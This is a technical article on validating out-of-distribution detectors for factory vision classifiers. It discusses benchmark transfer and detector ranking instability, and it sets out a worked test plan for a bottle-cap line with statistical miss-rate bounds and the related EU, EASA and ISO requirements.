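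On the melanoma images, AUROC rose only slightly with ImageNet accuracy, but the share of images classified correctly followed it more closely. Fang and colleagues also found that for four of the tasks, a network's average result on the other practical datasets predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did. This suggests that results from another production line may be a better guide for a plant than results from a public collection of web photographs, though none of the six datasets comes from a factory.

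These studies are compatible. When Fang and colleagues included their weakest networks, the trend was clearly positive on their datasets too. Large differences between classifiers seem to carry over even to quite different images. But an engineer choosing a detector usually faces small differences, and among good classifiers those often don't carry over.

### Why results on accuracy need not hold for detectors

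A classifier's accuracy depends only on valid images, and the plant trains the classifier on its own valid images. A better training method can therefore help with a plant's almonds as well as a benchmark's airplanes. A post-hoc detector, however, usually applies a fixed formula that nobody has fitted to the plant's foreign objects. Its benchmark score also depends on the outliers the tester chooses, so it can change by 30 points while the classifier and the valid images stay the same.

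A more accurate classifier doesn't reliably make a better detector either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), from the team behind ICONIC-444, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Up to the accuracy of the standard version, 76.2%, detection tended to improve with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38). Above that, the correlation was −0.08, so close to zero that accuracy barely predicted detection performance, though the paper describes the overall pattern as a rise followed by a fall.

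Detectors differed widely around this average. SCALE and ReAct became clearly worse with the more accurate classifiers, while GRAM hardly changed. Krumpl and colleagues trace the losses to training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. These methods narrow the range of the highest logits, so those of valid images and outliers overlap more. Engineers at a plant who adopt such a method to gain a point of accuracy could weaken their detector without noticing.

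Even where accuracy and detection do rise together, the detector may not have become better at recognising foreign content. According to *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), MSP often can't tell misclassified valid images from outliers, with an AUROC of around 50%. Suppose a classifier mislabels a share $e$ of the valid images, and MSP separates the correctly labelled ones from outliers with an AUROC of 95%. Its overall AUROC is then

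$$
0.95\,(1-e)+0.5\,e
$$

If $e$ falls from 20% to 5%, the AUROC rises from 86% to about 93%, even though MSP is no better at separating correctly labelled images from outliers.

Direct tests of detector rankings are also less encouraging than those of classifier rankings. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven CLIP-based detectors with 17 datasets of valid images. With its threshold set to accept 95% of the valid images, every detector accepted more than 80% of the outliers on at least one dataset. In a separate comparison, replacing CLIP with a similar model changed which detector was best in seven of 13 settings.

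They explain the reversals with two properties of the match between an image and the list of class names. The level is the strength of the best match, and the sharpness is how far the best match exceeds the average match. Suppose three classes of bottle cap match a real cap with strengths of 0.32, 0.30 and 0.30, and match a landscape with strengths of 0.18, 0.12 and 0.12. The cap has the higher level (0.32 against 0.18), but the landscape has the higher sharpness (0.04 against 0.01).

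MCM responds only to sharpness, so it would rate the cap as more suspicious. This fits its failure on almonds, where the class names were also very similar. On a dataset of bird species, MCM accepted 23% of the outliers, while a detector based on the highest logit, which responds to the level, accepted 2%. MCM did better than that detector on ImageNet.

De la Jara and colleagues recommend reporting a detector's worst dataset as well as its average, and retesting whenever the valid images or the model change. Their method combines level, sharpness and the original score, and rejects an image if any of the three is unusually low for a valid image. With MCM, it cut the average share of outliers accepted from 42.6% to 30.5%, which is still far too high for a factory. All these figures come from CLIP and similar models, so they don't apply directly to detectors added to a classifier that a plant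 has trained itself.

### A validation plan for a bottle-cap line

Suppose a plant makes 500,000 plastic bottle caps a day. Four cameras photograph the caps from above, and a classifier sorts them into good, scratched, misprinted and deformed. The plant wants a validator and can afford to lose 500 good caps a day, or 0.1%. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Specify valid inputs.** A valid image shows exactly one cap, with its whole rim in the frame, in one of the six colours the plant produces. The lamps must be within 10% of their normal brightness, and a printed line 0.3 mm wide must be visible. A scratched cap is valid, because the classifier has a class for it. Two inspectors independently apply these rules to several hundred doubtful images, and the engineers rewrite any rule on which the inspectors often disagree.
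2. **List invalid inputs by cause.** Maintenance logs, complaints and the people who work on the line are better sources for this list than public datasets.
3. **Collect or inject each cause.** Workers put real foreign objects on the belt, turn the lens out of focus and dim the lamps. Software is needed only for faults that occur in software, such as swapped colour channels.
4. **Split the data by day, camera and batch.** Weeks 1 to 8 are for development, weeks 9 and 10 for the threshold, and weeks 11 and 12 for the test. No batch of plastic appears in more than one period, and the engineers use the fourth camera only for the test.
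5. **Fix the threshold beforehand.** The engineers set it so that it rejects 0.1% of 100,000 valid images from weeks 9 and 10. Before opening the test data, they write down the threshold, the version of the program and the results that would count as a failure.
6. **Run the detector beside the live system.** In weeks 13 to 16, it scores every cap but cannot eject any.
7. **Report a bound for each cause.** The plant publishes no overall miss rate.

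Real faults are preferable to simulated ones because a method that works on simulated faults may fail on real ones. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares ten methods for predicting a classifier's accuracy on changed images, using 29 datasets. The methods worked on digital corruptions but not on the more complex changes found in real photographs. Predicting accuracy is a different task from rejecting single images, but a detector developed using only digital blur could also fail on real photographs.

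Objects that workers damage or plant on purpose are still useful for testing. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* notes that a dataset with hundreds of laboratory defects can be more valuable than one with a few real defects photographed from several sides. For the bottle caps, 300 different foreign objects that workers placed on the belt make a better test than 300 pictures of the only three that got there by accident.

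Settling everything before the test matters more in a plant than on a public benchmark, because the plant's test sets are smaller. Suppose an engineer tries 20 detectors on 100 foreign objects, and each detector has a true miss rate of 3% on such objects. Each detector then has a 4.8% chance of missing none of the 100. If the results were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of the 20 missed none. In practice the detectors would tend to miss the same objects, which lowers this figure, but the engineer would still be likely to pick a detector whose score was, by chance, better than its true performance.

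The parallel run measures the share of valid caps that the detector rejects in normal operation, which the earlier steps could only estimate. Engineers should compare this rate by day, camera and batch. If the fourth camera has a rejection rate of 0.6% and the others 0.1%, it needs its own threshold and then a new test. Inspectors also check a sample of the rejected images each day for valid caps that the specification had overlooked. The run provides little data on misses because invalid inputs are rare, so workers continue to place marked objects on the belt at random times and remove them further down the line.

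The final report might contain a table like this one, with invented results:

| Cause | Source of the test images | Trials | Missed | Miss rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign objects | real objects on the belt | 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Caps from other lines | real caps on the belt | 300 | 12 | 6.4% |
| Lamp failure | lamps dimmed or switched off | 40 | 0 | 7.2% |
| Wrong focus | lens turned by different amounts | 60 | 2 | 10.1% |
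| Dirty lens | dust, oil or water on the lens | 30 | 3 | 23.9% |
| Transmission faults | files altered by software | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The last column gives upper limits at 95% confidence, calculated by the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which Recht and colleagues also used for their accuracies. A lens that stays dirty for a thousand caps counts as one trial, and the detector counts as missing it if it accepts most of those caps. The detector missed 1.7% of all trials, but that figure is meaningless for production because it depends on how many trials of each kind the plant chose to run.

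Each limit has a 5% chance of being too low, so with six independent limits the chance that at least one is too low can reach 26%. To keep the combined chance at 5%, the plant can calculate each limit at 99.2% confidence. The limit for lamp failure then rises from 7.2% to 11.3%.

The remaining risk also has to be judged by how often each fault occurs. Suppose the logs show 1,000 foreign objects and 50 dirty lenses a year. At the limits in the table, the detector would miss 16 objects and 12 dirty lenses. Each dirty lens that goes unnoticed for eight hours affects about 42,000 caps. The plant could test many more dirty lenses to get a tighter limit, but cleaning the lenses every hour or using a batch test like the one in the press shop would probably be cheaper. Someone who knows how a wrongly sorted cap or a metal shaving can affect a customer then has to decide whether the remaining risk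 is acceptable.

### Causes that nobody has listed

The main objection to this plan is that nobody can list all invalid inputs. Hönel and Nordqvist justify training defect detectors only on good parts on similar grounds, because it is often impossible to specify every conceivable defect beforehand. The limits in the table apply only to the six causes that staff at the plant thought of, so they don't cover an unforeseen cause such as a moth settling on the lamp.

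Engineers can partly answer this objection by leaving whole causes out of development. They choose and tune the detector using five causes, test it on the sixth, and repeat this until each cause has been left out once. Each round must redo every decision that used invalid images, including the choice of detector. If the engineers picked KNN because it did well on dirty lenses, leaving dirty lenses out only when tuning $k$ would make the test too easy.

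Existing benchmarks do something similar with classes. For ICONIC-444, Krumpl and colleagues tuned their detectors on six non-food classes and tested them on others. But a new class of foreign object in front of the same camera is a smaller change than a new kind of fault. For the same reason, the bottle-cap plant should treat dust, oil and water on the lens as one cause. A detector tuned on dust will probably recognise oil too, but that is little evidence that it would recognise a moth on the lamp.

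The miss rate will probably be higher for causes left out of development than for causes used in it, as Lee and Kang found when they left out whole datasets. The plant should report the miss rates for the left-out causes, and the worst of them separately, because an unforeseen fault could resemble the known fault that is hardest to detect.

However, leaving causes out doesn't give a useful limit on the share of unknown causes that the detector could fail on. Even if it passes the test on all six causes, and the six are a random sample of everything that could go wrong, it could still fail on up to 39% of all causes, at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 5% would take 59 causes without a failure. The assumption of random sampling is also too favourable, because people tend to list the faults they can easily imagine.

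A plant can at least use its log to estimate how often new causes turn up. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of causes that have occurred exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a log contains 200 incidents and eight causes that occurred only once, about 4% of future incidents will come from causes not yet in the log, provided the line doesn't change. If the plant has tested every cause in the log, it can say that its limits cover roughly 96% of incidents and that it has no limit for the rest. After each new incident, it should add the cause to the list and repeat the test.

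### Official requirements for test data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the specific setting in which people will use the system, and developers must identify gaps in the data. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postpones the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

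A program that sorts bottle caps is probably not high-risk, but one that stops a press when it detects a hand might be. If a system falls under Article 10, CIFAR-10 could hardly count as representative test data, because its images have nothing to do with the system's intended purpose. The article does not specify a number of test images or a maximum miss rate, so the developer has to justify both.

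The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more specific in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance rather than law. Developers first describe the system's operating conditions, such as ranges of light, weather and altitude. They then have to show that their data cover these conditions completely and representatively, and keep the test data separate from the training data. EASA also expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the described conditions, which is the job of an input validator. The bottle-cap plan also specifies valid inputs before anyone collects an image.

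Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, developers derive their dataset requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, look for gaps in the data that could lead to dangerous errors, and keep monitoring the system after its release. The specification is voluntary and does not apply to factories, but a plant could use its method to allocate tests, running the most trials on the causes of error that could injure someone.
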